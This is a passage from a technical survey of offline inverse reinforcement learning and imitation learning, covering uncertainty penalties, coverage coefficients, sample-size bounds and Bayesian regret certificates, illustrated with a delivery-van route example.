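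In practice the designer has to estimate u from the logs. With 95% confidence, ten clean steps on the track show only that the probability of getting stuck is at most 26%. The penalty is then 2.3 per step, and the track's penalised return is about −13. On the bypass, 5,000 clean steps give a bound of 0.0006, which lowers its return only from 8 to 7.95. If the track were free of mud, pessimism would reduce the van's return by 2 until the logs contained about 134 clean steps on the track.

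*MOPO* (2020) proves a general guarantee for this approach when the reward is known. Write J(π) for the true return of policy π, and U(π) for the expected discounted total of u along its path in the model. The model misjudges the return of π by at most λU(π). After the penalty, the estimate therefore lies between J(π) − 2λU(π) and J(π). The learned policy π̂ has the highest penalised return, so

J(π̂) ≥ penalised return of π̂ ≥ penalised return of demonstrator ≥ J(demonstrator) − 2λU(demonstrator).

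Regret is thus at most 2λU(demonstrator), however uncertain the model is elsewhere. For the van this is 2 × 9 × 0.006 ≈ 0.11.

The argument fails if u is too small. Neural-network methods usually train several models and use their disagreement as u, but models trained on the same ten clean steps may all predict that the track is free of mud. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often degrade performance. When the estimates are good enough, the penalty works as expected. In tests with a four-legged robot, *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) found that policies trained without a penalty reached higher rewards in the model but visited more uncertain states. A larger penalty narrowed the gap between the model's predictions and results in a simulator, but also lowered the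 reward in the model.

An alternative to a penalty is to train the policy against the worst plausible dynamics in states outside the data. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) says that in earlier experiments this performed about as well as a penalty and needed less tuning. Values can also be overestimated for reasons other than model error. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that value estimates exploded during training even though the rewards collected in the model were close to the true ones. A penalty for model uncertainty can't fully fix this, because it is zero when the model is correct.

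*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) illustrates that pessimism about return also differs from ROIL's criterion. Suppose that route A returns between 4 and 6 and route B between 3 and 7. A pessimist takes A because its lowest possible return is higher. Either route has a worst-case regret of 3, and choosing between them by coin toss halves it to 1.5. Choosing A therefore gives the best guaranteed return, while randomising gives the smallest worst-case regret.

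### Covering the demonstrator or covering every policy

A coverage coefficient measures how well logs suit a given policy. Chang, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, define it for the demonstrator as

C = max over (s,a) of (demonstrator's frequency of (s,a)) / (frequency of (s,a) in the logs).

If the demonstrator spends 20% of its steps on a motorway that makes up 5% of the logs, C is at least 4. If the demonstrator does something the logging process never does, C is infinite. C differs from the ratio in Spencer and colleagues' Goldilocks regime, which compares the learner's visits with the demonstrator's.

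Covering every policy means the coefficient stays bounded whichever policy replaces the demonstrator in the formula. A planner without a penalty needs this, because an error anywhere could lead it to choose a bad policy. A pessimistic planner needs only the demonstrator's coefficient to be small. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves bounds that differ in the same way for one-step decisions, using an averaged coefficient. But its pessimistic method is harder to run, because the designer must know the coefficient of every candidate policy and the size of the estimation error.

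With continuous states the ratio is often infinite, because no logged state recurs exactly. In that case, Chang and colleagues compare how much the demonstrations and the logs vary in each direction of a feature space. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) also weakens the requirement, by averaging over the models that remain plausible given the data, which gives a coefficient no larger than the worst-case one.

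### MILO: matching the demonstrator inside a penalised model

Chang and colleagues' algorithm, MILO, extends pessimism to the case where the reward is unknown. It uses a small set of state-action pairs from the demonstrator and a large set of transitions logged under another policy, which may be much worse than the demonstrator. It assumes costs between 0 and 1 and episodes of H steps.

1. Fit a model to the logged transitions, with a bound σ(s,a) on the total error in its next-state probabilities. For a finite problem, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of records of that pair.
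2. Set the penalty to b(s,a) = H × min(σ(s,a), 2).
3. Choose the policy π that solves

min over π, max over f, of (average of f + b along π's path in the model) − (average of f over the demonstrator's pairs),

where f ranges over a class F of candidate costs. Without b this would be ordinary occupancy matching in the fitted model. The logged transitions show where actions lead, so they can be useful even if the policy that produced them is not worth copying.

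If F contains the true cost, the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy and σ is a valid bound, then with probability at least 1−2δ

regret ≤ 8H² × (average of min(σ, 1) over the demonstrator's visits) + 2H√(log(2|F|/δ)/(2nₑ)),

where nₑ is the number of demonstrated pairs. The first term is the cost of not knowing the dynamics. In a finite problem with enough logs, it shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where n is the number of logged transitions, so logs with four times the coefficient must be four times as large. The second term is the sampling error in the demonstrations, and more logs don't reduce it.

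These bounds are too loose to certify a system. With H = 100, no policy can have a regret above 100, but an average σ of only 0.001 already makes the first term 80. With 5,000 demonstrated pairs, 1,000 candidate costs and δ = 0.05, the second term is 6.5.

Chang and colleagues point out that the second term grows linearly with H, while the standard bound for cloning grows with H². This advantage disappears where Foster and colleagues' linear bound for cloning applies. MILO still has the advantage that its second term depends on the number of candidate costs rather than candidate policies, which helps when the demonstrator's motives are simpler than its behaviour.

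In their experiments, Chang and colleagues replaced σ with the disagreement between neural networks and added a cloning term, so the theorem doesn't cover the version they tested. They tested MILO on five simulated robots, each with a million logged transitions from policies whose scores were 25% to 66% of the demonstrator's. MILO did better than cloning on all five and came close to the demonstrator on three. For the humanoid, the demonstrator supplied only 100 state-action pairs. MILO generally did worse without the penalty.

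They then tested MILO on logs from lower-scoring policies, using the logging policy's score as a rough proxy for coverage. The table gives MILO's score as a fraction of the demonstrator's.

| Robot | Original logs | Logs from a policy about half as good | Logs from a random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Humanoid | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Hopper | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Walker | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
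| Half-cheetah | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Halving the quality of the logging policy barely changed the results on the ant task but ruined them on the half-cheetah task. A logging policy's score is therefore a poor guide to whether its logs contain the demonstrator's behavior.

### Offline ML-IRL: inferring a reward inside a penalised model

MILO produces a policy, while Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, set out to recover a reward as well. Their method, Offline ML-IRL, looks for the reward that makes the demonstrator's recorded actions most likely:

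max over θ of the expected discounted total of log π_θ(a|s) along the demonstrator's trips.

Here π_θ is the policy that maximises reward plus entropy, minus an uncertainty penalty, in the fitted model. Solving for π_θ from scratch at every θ would take too long, so the algorithm alternates between small updates to the policy and to θ.

1. Fit the world model and define the penalty.
2. Improve the current policy by one step for the current reward in the penalised model.
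3. Take one recorded trip and simulate one trip with the current policy. Adjust θ to raise the reward along the recorded trip and lower it along the simulated one.
4. Return to step 2.

The reward must change slowly enough for the policy to keep up. Zeng and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, every such point is a global optimum of the algorithm's objective. That objective differs from the true likelihood by an amount proportional to the model's average error over the demonstrator's visits. The logged data therefore only need to cover those visits, and with enough transitions the log-likelihood comes within ε of its maximum.

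This is a guarantee about likelihood. If the demonstrator's policy is itself π_θ for some θ, the likelihood gap equals the average KL divergence between the demonstrator's action probabilities and the learner's, divided by 1−γ. A regret bound then follows from Pinsker's inequality. For rewards between 0 and 1,

regret ≤ √(ε/2)/(1−γ)^1.5.

At γ = 0.99, an ε of 0.01 gives a bound of 71 out of a possible 100. Lowering the bound to 1 requires ε = 0.000002.

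The condition is also demanding, because π_θ is optimal in the fitted model with its penalties, while a real demonstrator acts in the real world. In the van example, with a penalty of 0.45 per step on the track, the bypass leads the track in the penalised model by 8w − (10w − 4.5) = 4.5 − 2w. The lead is 2.5 when w = 1 and 6.5 when w = −1. A larger lead makes the recorded choice more likely, so maximum likelihood selects w = −1. The penalty corrects the ranking of the policies, so the van rightly takes the bypass, but the inferred reward still has the wrong sign and would mislead a planner on any other road.

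*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) is similarly reserved, describing Offline ML-IRL as essentially a penalized neural version of the Hotz–Miller estimator, which economists use to infer preferences from sequences of choices. According to the note, the method inherits that estimator's strengths and weaknesses, and the same penalty could be added to other estimators.

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots with 5,000 demonstrations. The "medium" logs come from a middling policy, the "medium-replay" logs come from its training history, and the "medium-expert" logs combine data from the middling policy and a good one. ValueDICE, an occupancy-matching method, and the cloning baseline used only the demonstrations.

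| Robot | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert | Cloning | ValueDICE | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,453 | 3,046 | 3,347 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,512 |
| Half-cheetah | 7,641 | 9,237 | 11,231 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 12,175 |
| Walker | 3,989 | 3,995 | 4,201 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 5,384 |

Offline ML-IRL had the highest average score in all six half-cheetah and walker settings, but in none of the three hopper settings. Its scores rose with the coverage of the logs, as the theory predicts. CLARE, another model-based method, scored below 1,000 in each of the half-cheetah and walker settings. Zeng and colleagues say this is because CLARE matches the visits in all the data, most of which did not come from the demonstrator.

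They also used a reward learned from one set of logs to label the transitions in another. A policy trained on those labels scored about as well as one learned directly from the second set, which suggests that the reward encodes more than the demonstrated actions. However, both sets came from the same simulated robot, so the test doesn't show that the reward would still work if the dynamics changed.

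### What logs can reveal about the reward

The van's sign error has a deeper cause than the choice of algorithm. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli study finite problems with a deterministic, optimal demonstrator. Earlier definitions of the feasible reward set required the demonstrator's policy to be optimal in every state, including states it never visits. The paper's definition requires only that the policy maximise return from the start states. The paper proves that even this set is impossible to learn in general when the logs omit some state-action pairs, however many records there are.

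Whether a reward explains a choice depends on the alternatives, and the value of an alternative depends on where it leads. For the van, w = 1 explains taking the bypass if the chance of getting stuck on the track is above 2.8%, and w = −1 explains it if the chance is lower. Without records from the track, nobody can tell which value of w explains the choice.

The logs do determine two other sets. The first contains the rewards that explain the demonstrations under every dynamics consistent with the logs, and the second contains those that explain them under at least one. The true feasible set lies between the two, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that no tighter limits can be learned. When the track is missing from the logs, w = 1 and w = −1 belong only to the second set, while the uninformative w = 0 belongs to both.

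With finite data, the dynamics are uncertain even for recorded actions. The algorithm PIRLO therefore considers every model within a confidence region around the estimate and returns two sets of rewards. With high probability, the smaller set contains only feasible rewards and the larger set contains all of them. A designer can check in polynomial time whether a candidate reward is feasible, infeasible or undecided. If the chance of getting stuck, estimated from enough records, is clearly above 2.8%, PIRLO can accept w = 1 and reject w = −1.

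If the logs contain only the demonstrator's trips, every reward in the smaller set must give the demonstrator's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in the same state. Such a reward can't represent a driver who pays a toll now to save time later. Lazzati and colleagues remark that this brings IRL close to behaviour cloning. If the logs also show that another action leads somewhere different, the smaller set includes rewards that give that action more immediate reward than the demonstrator's.

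To imitate the demonstrator in the same environment, a designer therefore needs logs that cover what the demonstrator does. Learning a reward for use elsewhere also requires logs that cover actions the demonstrator chose not to take. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) similarly notes that choosing an arbitrary feasible reward is harmless when every feasible reward behaves like the true reward in the intended application.

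PIRLO's guarantee does not bound regret either. An accurate reward would limit regret, but PIRLO estimates a set of rewards that always contains the zero reward.

### Regret bounds and benchmark scores in recent work

Some recent theory avoids modelling the dynamics. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) learns action values from demonstrations alone. It assumes that the environment's structure gives action values a known form, rather than making the usual assumption that the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) learns a model, but its main analysis concerns learners that can still interact with the environment, so a designer with only logs can't apply its guarantees directly.

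In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025) consider the risk of unusually bad trips as well as expected return. They treat the reward for each state and action as a random quantity and infer its distribution. The method looks for rewards under which the demonstrator is no more likely than the learner to get a return below any given level, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. The learner then maximises a risk measure, which in the main experiments is the average of the worst 5% of returns.

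Wu and colleagues tested their method on robots that occasionally incurred large penalties for unsafe movement, using 10 trajectories from a cautious demonstrator. On the half-cheetah, the method scored 3,469, compared with 3,540 for the demonstrator and 2,828 for behavior cloning. On the hopper, the scores were 886, 892 and 346. Offline ML-IRL scored only 826 on the half-cheetah and 192 on the hopper. They attribute its low scores to a transition model learned from data that was gathered under a different objective and didn't match the cautious demonstrator. The comparison therefore shows the effect of poor data coverage more than the relative quality of the two algorithms.

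Wu and colleagues' results with ordinary rewards need some care. They list cloning at 623 ± 56 on the half-cheetah, but Zeng and colleagues report that figure for CLARE and give cloning 4,472. On the same robot, Offline ML-IRL scored 11,231 and the distributional method 7,779, although Wu and colleagues say their method reaches 11,239 with the same amount of data.

Wu and colleagues' theorems show that training approaches a stationary point, but they don't bound regret. The method estimates the learner's returns by combining the demonstrator's recorded states with the learner's actions. If the learner would leave the demonstrator's route, the estimate still uses the states along that route, so it can miss the consequences of leaving. Wu and colleagues don't claim to recover a unique true reward.

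| Method | What the theory guarantees | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO, with a known reward | Bounded loss against any policy whose path the model predicts well | The uncertainty estimate is a valid error bound |
| MILO, as analysed | Bounded regret relative to the demonstrator | Logs cover the demonstrator; the error bound is valid |
| MILO, with neural networks | No regret bound; good benchmark scores | — |
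| Offline ML-IRL | Near-optimal likelihood for linear rewards | Logs cover the demonstrator; a regret bound also requires its policy to be optimal in the penalised model |
| PIRLO | Limits on the set of feasible rewards | Finite problem; deterministic, optimal demonstrator |
| *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* | Bounded loss relative to the demonstrator | Action values take a known form |
| Distributional IRL | Convergence of training; good benchmark scores | Bounded, smoothly varying rewards and idealised updates |

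## Estimating how many demonstrations are needed

A designer can estimate in advance how many demonstrations will make their sampling error small enough, or keep recording them until a certificate computed from the data is tight enough. More logged transitions don't reduce this sampling error.

### The basic count

Take the usual class of weighted rewards, with k features between 0 and 1. The discounted total of one feature over one trip then lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n independent totals can be from its expected value:

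P(error in one feature > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²(1−γ)²).

The probability that at least one of the k estimates is off by more than ε is at most k times this, which is called a union bound. Setting it equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²(1−γ)²).

With this many trips, every estimate is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1−δ. The feature expectations of the demonstrator's policy are then within ε of the estimates, so those of the policy that best matches the estimates must be too. By the triangle inequality, this policy's feature expectations are within 2ε of the demonstrator's, and its regret is at most 2ε.

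For 10 features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 300 trips. At γ = 0.99 it gives about 30,000, but the maximum return also rises from 10 to 100, so a regret of 2 falls from 20% of the maximum to 2%. If the designer instead sets ε to a fixed share of the maximum return, here 10%, the factor (1−γ) cancels, and 300 trips guarantee a regret of at most 20% of the maximum at any discount factor. This choice works poorly when single events matter. At γ = 0.99, 20% of the maximum is 20, so if a collision lowers the return by 1, the guarantee allows a loss equal to 20 immediate collisions.

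The number of trips needed depends far more on the accuracy required than on the number of features or the confidence level. Starting from 300 trips, halving ε raises the count to 1,200, while going from 10 features to 1,000 raises it only to 530. Reducing the failure probability from 5% to 0.1% raises it to about 500. The formula also allows for trips that vary as much as the bounds on the features permit. If the designer knows that each feature's total always falls in a range half as wide, 75 trips are enough. The designer must know this from the task itself, because a few similar recordings may not include the unusual trips.

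For the same regret, Abbeel and Ng's theorem requires exactly k times as many trips, which is 3,000 in the example. They control the Euclidean length of the gap vector, so each of the k estimates must be more accurate by a factor of √k, and the count grows with the square of that factor. Syed and Schapire work with the largest single gap, so their count grows only with the logarithm of k, as the basic count does. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that such counts refer to different performance measures. For instance, Syed and Schapire's bound also subtracts the guaranteed improvement v*.

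### What the designer assumes is small

The basic count doesn't depend on the number of states, because it assumes known dynamics and few features. Other analyses assume that a different quantity is small. The table applies four published or derived bounds to the same target, a regret of at most 10% of the maximum return, with δ = 0.05 where the bound uses it.

| What is small | Example | Sufficient data | Main conditions |
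|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 10 | 1,200 trips | Known dynamics |
| Number of states | 1,000, with 100-step trips | 440,000 trips | Deterministic demonstrator; bounds average regret only |
| Number of candidate policies | 1 million | 1,400 trips | Deterministic demonstrator whose policy is a candidate |
| Number of candidate rewards | 1 million | 2,650 one-step demonstrations | Optimal demonstrator |

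The policy count comes from Foster and colleagues' bound for cloning with log loss. A million policies is a very small class, since 20 yes-or-no choices produce that many. The class of every deterministic policy for 1,000 states and two actions has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ members, which raises the count to about 56,000 trips. The row for states gives 440,000, also for 1,000 states, because that count allows the demonstrator to follow a different rule at every step of the trip.

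### Limits that apply to every method

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives an estimate based on the number of states, |S|. If a policy copies every recorded action of a deterministic demonstrator, its expected regret after learning from N demonstrations of H steps each is at most proportional to |S|H²/N. The policy can err only in states that don't appear in the demonstrations, and the demonstrator spends at most about |S|/N of its time in those.

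They also prove that when the dynamics are unknown, no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. In their construction, the demonstrator's action always leads to a new state drawn at random, and every other action leads to a dead end with no further reward. Suppose there are 100 rare states, each with a probability of 1/10,001 at every step, and the learner has 10,000 recorded trips. For any given step, each rare state has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings at that step. If there are two actions and the learner guesses between them in the states it hasn't seen, it chooses the one that leads to the dead end at about 0.18% of steps, and its expected regret over 100 steps is about 9.

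Querying a live demonstrator doesn't improve the worst-case rate, because a learner that leaves the demonstrator's route reaches the dead end and learns nothing more on that trip. However, the example depends on the demonstrator changing its rule from step to step. If one rule applied throughout, each trip would offer 100 chances to record what the demonstrator does in a rare state, and 10,000 trips would almost certainly cover all the rare states.

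Rajaraman and colleagues prove a smaller lower bound, proportional to |S|H/N, when the learner knows the dynamics. Their proof uses a task in which the learner stays in its start state for the whole trip. If no recording began in that state, even perfect knowledge of the dynamics doesn't reveal which action the demonstrator would take there. Their algorithm MIMIC-MD achieves |S|H^1.5/N for a deterministic demonstrator, and the later paper *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) raises the lower bound to H^1.5/N for three or more states. Knowing the dynamics therefore improves the dependence on trip length by a factor of √H, or 10 for 100-step trips.

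MIMIC-MD works in three steps.

1. Split the recorded trips into two halves, and copy every action in the first half.
2. In the second half, find the trips that pass through a state missing from the first half. Estimate how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state from that point on.
3. Among the policies that copy the first half, choose the one that matches these frequencies best.

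Ordinary occupancy matching estimates all the demonstrator's visits, and its error shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of demonstrations. MIMIC-MD has to match only the small share of trajectories that reach unrecorded states, so its error can shrink as 1/N. Rajaraman and colleagues conjecture that ordinary matching can't achieve this rate, because it may choose a different action even in states where the demonstrator's action is recorded.

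Randomness in the demonstrator's choices hardly changes the cloning rate for expected regret. If the van's driver takes the bypass on 70% of trips, ten recordings may show six or eight bypass trips, but these errors cancel when averaged over all the datasets the designer might have collected. They need not cancel in the one dataset the designer has. A bound that holds with high probability for a single dataset can therefore require many more trips than a bound on expected regret.

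### Many acceptable actions but few candidate rewards

Estimates based on policies are higher than necessary when the demonstrator chooses freely among equally good actions. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, consider a language model that learns from solved mathematics problems. A problem may have millions of correct solutions, so describing how a person chooses among them takes far more information than describing what makes a solution correct. They therefore assume a small class 𝓡 of candidate rewards and let the demonstrator follow any policy.

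Maximum likelihood can fail in this setting. Suppose the van meets many different junctions, and there are two candidate rewards. Under the first, only the bypass is acceptable, and under the second, either road is. The demonstrator always takes the bypass, which fits both rewards. If the learner may use any policy that is optimal under either reward, maximum likelihood does not favor the bypass at a junction with no recording, so the learner may take the high street there, which is wrong if the first reward is true.

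Joshi and colleagues' algorithm instead keeps a weight, initially 1, for every candidate reward. In the simplest version, each action is either right or wrong under a given reward, and every demonstration is right under the true reward. The algorithm handles each example as follows.

1. Choose the action with the largest total weight of rewards that accept it.
2. Look at the demonstrated action, and set the weight of every reward that rejects it to zero.
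3. Double the weight of each reward that accepts the demonstrated action but rejects the learner's. Leave the weight unchanged if the reward accepts both.

At each junction, the bypass has the support of both rewards and the high street of only one, so the learner takes the bypass.

The doubling limits the learner's mistakes even though the learner is never told whether its own action was right. The learner's action had at least as much total weight as the demonstrated one, so step 3 adds no more weight than step 2 removes, and the total never rises above its initial value of |𝓡|. Each mistake under the true reward doubles that reward's weight, so after M mistakes its weight is 2^M. Since 2^M ≤ |𝓡|, the learner makes at most log₂|𝓡| mistakes, which is 19 for a million candidate rewards. A simple majority vote among the rewards still consistent with the data can make a number of mistakes proportional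 to |𝓡|.

For graded rewards and imperfect demonstrators, the algorithm changes the weights more gently. Write L for the demonstrator's total loss against the best possible actions. With a step size η between 0 and 1, the learner's total regret relative to the demonstrator is at most

2ηL + log|𝓡|/η.

When L is zero, η can be constant, and regret stays below a fixed limit however many examples there are. Otherwise, a good choice of η makes regret proportional to √(L log|𝓡|).

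To turn this into a policy for new cases, Joshi and colleagues run through m demonstrations once and save the policy used at each step. For each new case, the learner picks one of these policies at random. If the demonstrator is optimal, then with probability at least 1−δ, the average regret is at most

(16 log|𝓡| + 12 log(2/δ)) / m.

This gives the 2,650 demonstrations in the table. If the demonstrator might be arbitrarily poor, the corresponding bound requires about 320,000, so evidence that the demonstrator is good can greatly reduce the number needed.

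The number of demonstrations doesn't measure how much computation the algorithm needs. The algorithm has to find the action with the highest weighted reward over the entire class of candidate rewards, and a reward model with a million 32-bit parameters has up to 2^32,000,000 versions, too many to weight individually. The analysis covers single decisions. It also covers tasks with deterministic dynamics by treating a whole sequence of actions as one decision. For random but known dynamics, Syed and Schapire's method has the same logarithmic dependence on the number of candidate rewards if the designer makes each one a feature, but its error shrinks only as 1/√m, even for an optimal demonstrator.

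### Planning over a shorter horizon

When demonstrations are scarce, it can help to plan less far ahead than the demonstrator does. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a deterministic, optimal demonstrator with discount factor γ₀ and a learner that uses a smaller γ, both to infer the reward and to compute its policy. For N recorded state-action pairs and rewards between 0 and 1, they bound the learner's loss, measured under the true reward and γ₀, by

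2/(1−γ)² × √(log(|S||Π_γ|/(2δ)) / (2N)) + (γ₀ − γ)/((1−γ₀)(1−γ)),

where Π_γ is the set of policies that are optimal for some reward at discount factor γ. The first term is the error in the inferred reward, and it grows with γ. The second is the cost of short-sighted planning, and it disappears when γ reaches γ₀.

In an example with 100 states, two actions, γ₀ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, we assume that Π_γ always contains all 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies. With 10,000 pairs, the bound is 12.3 at γ = 0.9, which is more than the maximum possible loss of 10, and 8.0 at γ = 0.75. With a million pairs, it is 1.2 at γ = 0.9 and 6.2 at γ = 0.75. These bounds are too loose for choosing γ, but they show how the best choice moves towards γ₀ as the number of pairs grows.

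Xu and colleagues attribute the effect to overfitting. They argue that a longer horizon makes more policies optimal for some reward, so a small dataset can fit the wrong one more easily. But their definition of Π_γ allows any reward function over states and actions. Any policy is optimal at every γ if the reward is 1 for the actions it takes and 0 for all others, so the number of optimal policies wouldn't grow with the horizon. The explanation requires a more restricted reward class, such as one based on a few features. In the example above, the trade-off comes entirely from the factor 1/(1−γ)².

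They tested the idea by adding cross-validation to two algorithms, Ng and Russell's linear program and maximum-entropy IRL, so that each learned γ along with the reward. Experiments on four tasks supported the analysis, with a shorter horizon often giving better policies and taking less computation, especially when demonstrations were scarce. A designer using this method should keep the learned reward and γ together, because a reward fitted with a short horizon may work poorly with a longer one. Cross-validation tests the policy only on states like those in the demonstrations, so it can't show which γ would work best after a distribution shift.

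### Rates for demonstrators that value randomness

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use a maximum-entropy model of the demonstrator to estimate a reward in two stages. They first fit the demonstrator's action probabilities π(a|s) by behaviour cloning. Every reward that explains those probabilities then has the form

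λ log π(a|s) + f(s) − γ × (expected f at the next state),

where λ is the value placed on randomness and f can be any function of the state with finite mean square over the demonstrator's visits. They choose the f that makes the reward's mean square as small as possible over those visits. This makes the answer unique by convention, but it doesn't reveal which of the compatible rewards the demonstrator really had.

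If a policy class has about D parameters and contains the demonstrator's policy, the error in the action probabilities, measured by KL divergence, and the squared error in the chosen reward both shrink roughly in proportion to D/N. If the designer assumes only that action values vary smoothly with the state, the rate becomes N^(−2β/(2β+d)), where d is the number of state variables and β measures smoothness. For β = 2, halving the squared error takes 2.8 times as much data with two state variables and 11 times as much with ten. Belomestny and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same exponent, so a better algorithm can't avoid this growth without further assumptions.

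These rates measure errors at states the demonstrator visits and don't bound regret elsewhere. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) improves the rates for rewards that are weighted sums of features. It leaves open whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and computationally practical when the dynamics are random.

Some published counts refer to simulator samples instead of demonstrations. The algorithm in *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, 2024) needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε² to find a reward for which the demonstrator is within ε of optimal, and proportional to 1/ε⁴ to bring the learned policy within ε of the demonstrator's. The designer can generate these samples without recording anyone, but they don't replace missing demonstrations.

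### Why a recorded step is not a sample

Hoeffding's inequality applies to independent trips, but the steps within a trip are not independent. Once the van has turned onto the bypass, it stays there, so a trip's 1,000 recorded steps contain only one choice of road. If the driver takes the bypass on 70% of trips, the standard error of the share estimated from ten trips is 0.14. Treating all 10,000 steps as independent would give 0.005, about 30 times too small.

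If the later states of a process depend little on where it started, one long recording can replace several short ones. Belomestny and colleagues measure this dependence with the mixing time τ, the number of steps until the distribution of states and actions is close to its long-run frequencies, wherever the recording started. Their bounds depend on N/τ instead of N. If τ is 1,000 steps, a recording of 300,000 steps gives about as much information as 300 independent samples. A faster camera adds records but also raises τ in steps, so it adds little information. The van that never leaves its road has no finite mixing time, so only new trips add independent samples.

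### Which counts survive off-policy data

The basic feature count fails for off-policy demonstrations because more records can't correct an unrepresentative choice of states. The count for cloning also changes, because the states the demonstrator visits most may no longer be recorded most. Suppose the demonstrator passes through a roundabout on 20% of trips. Fourteen ordinary trips give a 95% chance of recording it at least once. If designers instead draw isolated states from a source where the roundabout makes up 0.1% of the records, they need about 3,000 draws for the same chance. Coverage coefficients describe this mismatch in general. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) studies reward inference from such data, with states from one policy and actions from the demonstrator.

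Joshi and colleagues' guarantee for new cases requires the demonstrated states to be independent draws from those the learner will face. An optimal demonstrator may pick any optimal action in each state, even one chosen in response to earlier examples.

For ROIL, and for any method that uses only the demonstrator's action in each state, the count that matters is the number of distinct states covered. If a task has 1,000 states and the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, 1,000 answers, one per state, determine the whole policy. Covering every state by choosing states uniformly at random would take about 7,500 answers on average.

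## Certifying regret when the true reward is unknown

A number of samples fixed in advance must be large enough for every reward in the class, including rewards that the recorded actions make very unlikely. A designer who already has recordings can instead work out which rewards are plausible given those actions and how much a particular policy would lose under them. This gives a certificate for that policy, an upper bound on its loss that holds with a stated probability.

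### A distribution over rewards

Bayesian IRL starts with a prior, which assigns each candidate reward a probability before anyone looks at the recordings. It also needs a model of how the demonstrator chooses. The usual model allows mistakes but makes costly ones rarer:

P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ_R(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ_R(s,b)).

Here Q_R(s,a) is the return under reward R from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. At β = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and as β grows its choices approach the optimal ones. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of R is proportional to its prior probability times the product of P(a | s, R) over all recorded state-action pairs.

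Suppose the van's driver has one of four motives, all equally likely at first. The results below are for β = 2 and two recorded trips that both took the bypass.

| Weights (speed, pedestrians) | Chance of taking the bypass | Posterior after two bypass trips | Loss from always taking the bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 88% | 54.1% | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 77% | 41.2% | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | 23% | 3.7% | 0.6 |
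| (0, 1) | 12% | 1.0% | 1 |

The formula uses only the action taken in each recorded state. It requires no assumption about how often the demonstrator visits those states, so it applies equally to off-policy demonstrations and ordinary trips.

When the weights can take any value, a program can't list every candidate reward, so it draws samples from the posterior. It usually does this by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the space of weights. At each step, the program proposes a small change to the weights, solves the planning problem for the new reward and compares that reward's posterior probability with the current one's. It always accepts a more probable reward and sometimes accepts a less probable one. Over a long run, the share of steps near each reward is proportional to its posterior probability. Solving a planning problem at every step takes the largest share of the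 computation.

### Reading a limit from sorted losses

*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) uses these samples to compute a bound for any policy, regardless of the method that produced it.

1. Draw N rewards from the posterior.
2. For each reward, compute the policy's loss, which is the best possible return minus the policy's return.
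3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
4. Choose a quantile α, such as 95%, and report the loss at a rank slightly above αN.

The target is the α-quantile of the loss, which is the smallest level that the loss stays at or below with probability at least α. In finance, this is called the value at risk. A van that always takes the bypass has a loss of 0 with probability 95.3%, so its 95% quantile is 0. Its 99% quantile is 0.6.

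The rank has to exceed αN because the samples might under-represent the bad rewards. With 100 independent samples, the second-largest loss is a suitable limit for the 95% quantile. It falls below the true quantile only if at least 99 of the 100 losses do, and each has at most a 95% chance of doing so. The probability of failure is therefore at most

0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.95⁹⁹ × 0.05 ≈ 0.037,

which leaves a confidence of 96%. The third-largest loss would give only 88%. With N samples, even the largest loss fails with probability 0.95^N, which is above 5% for any N below 59. Fewer than 59 samples therefore can't bound the 95% quantile with 95% confidence, and the 99% quantile needs at least 299.

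The 95% quantile describes uncertainty about the demonstrator's reward, which only more informative demonstrations can reduce. The 96% confidence describes sampling error in the computation, which a longer run reduces without new demonstrations.

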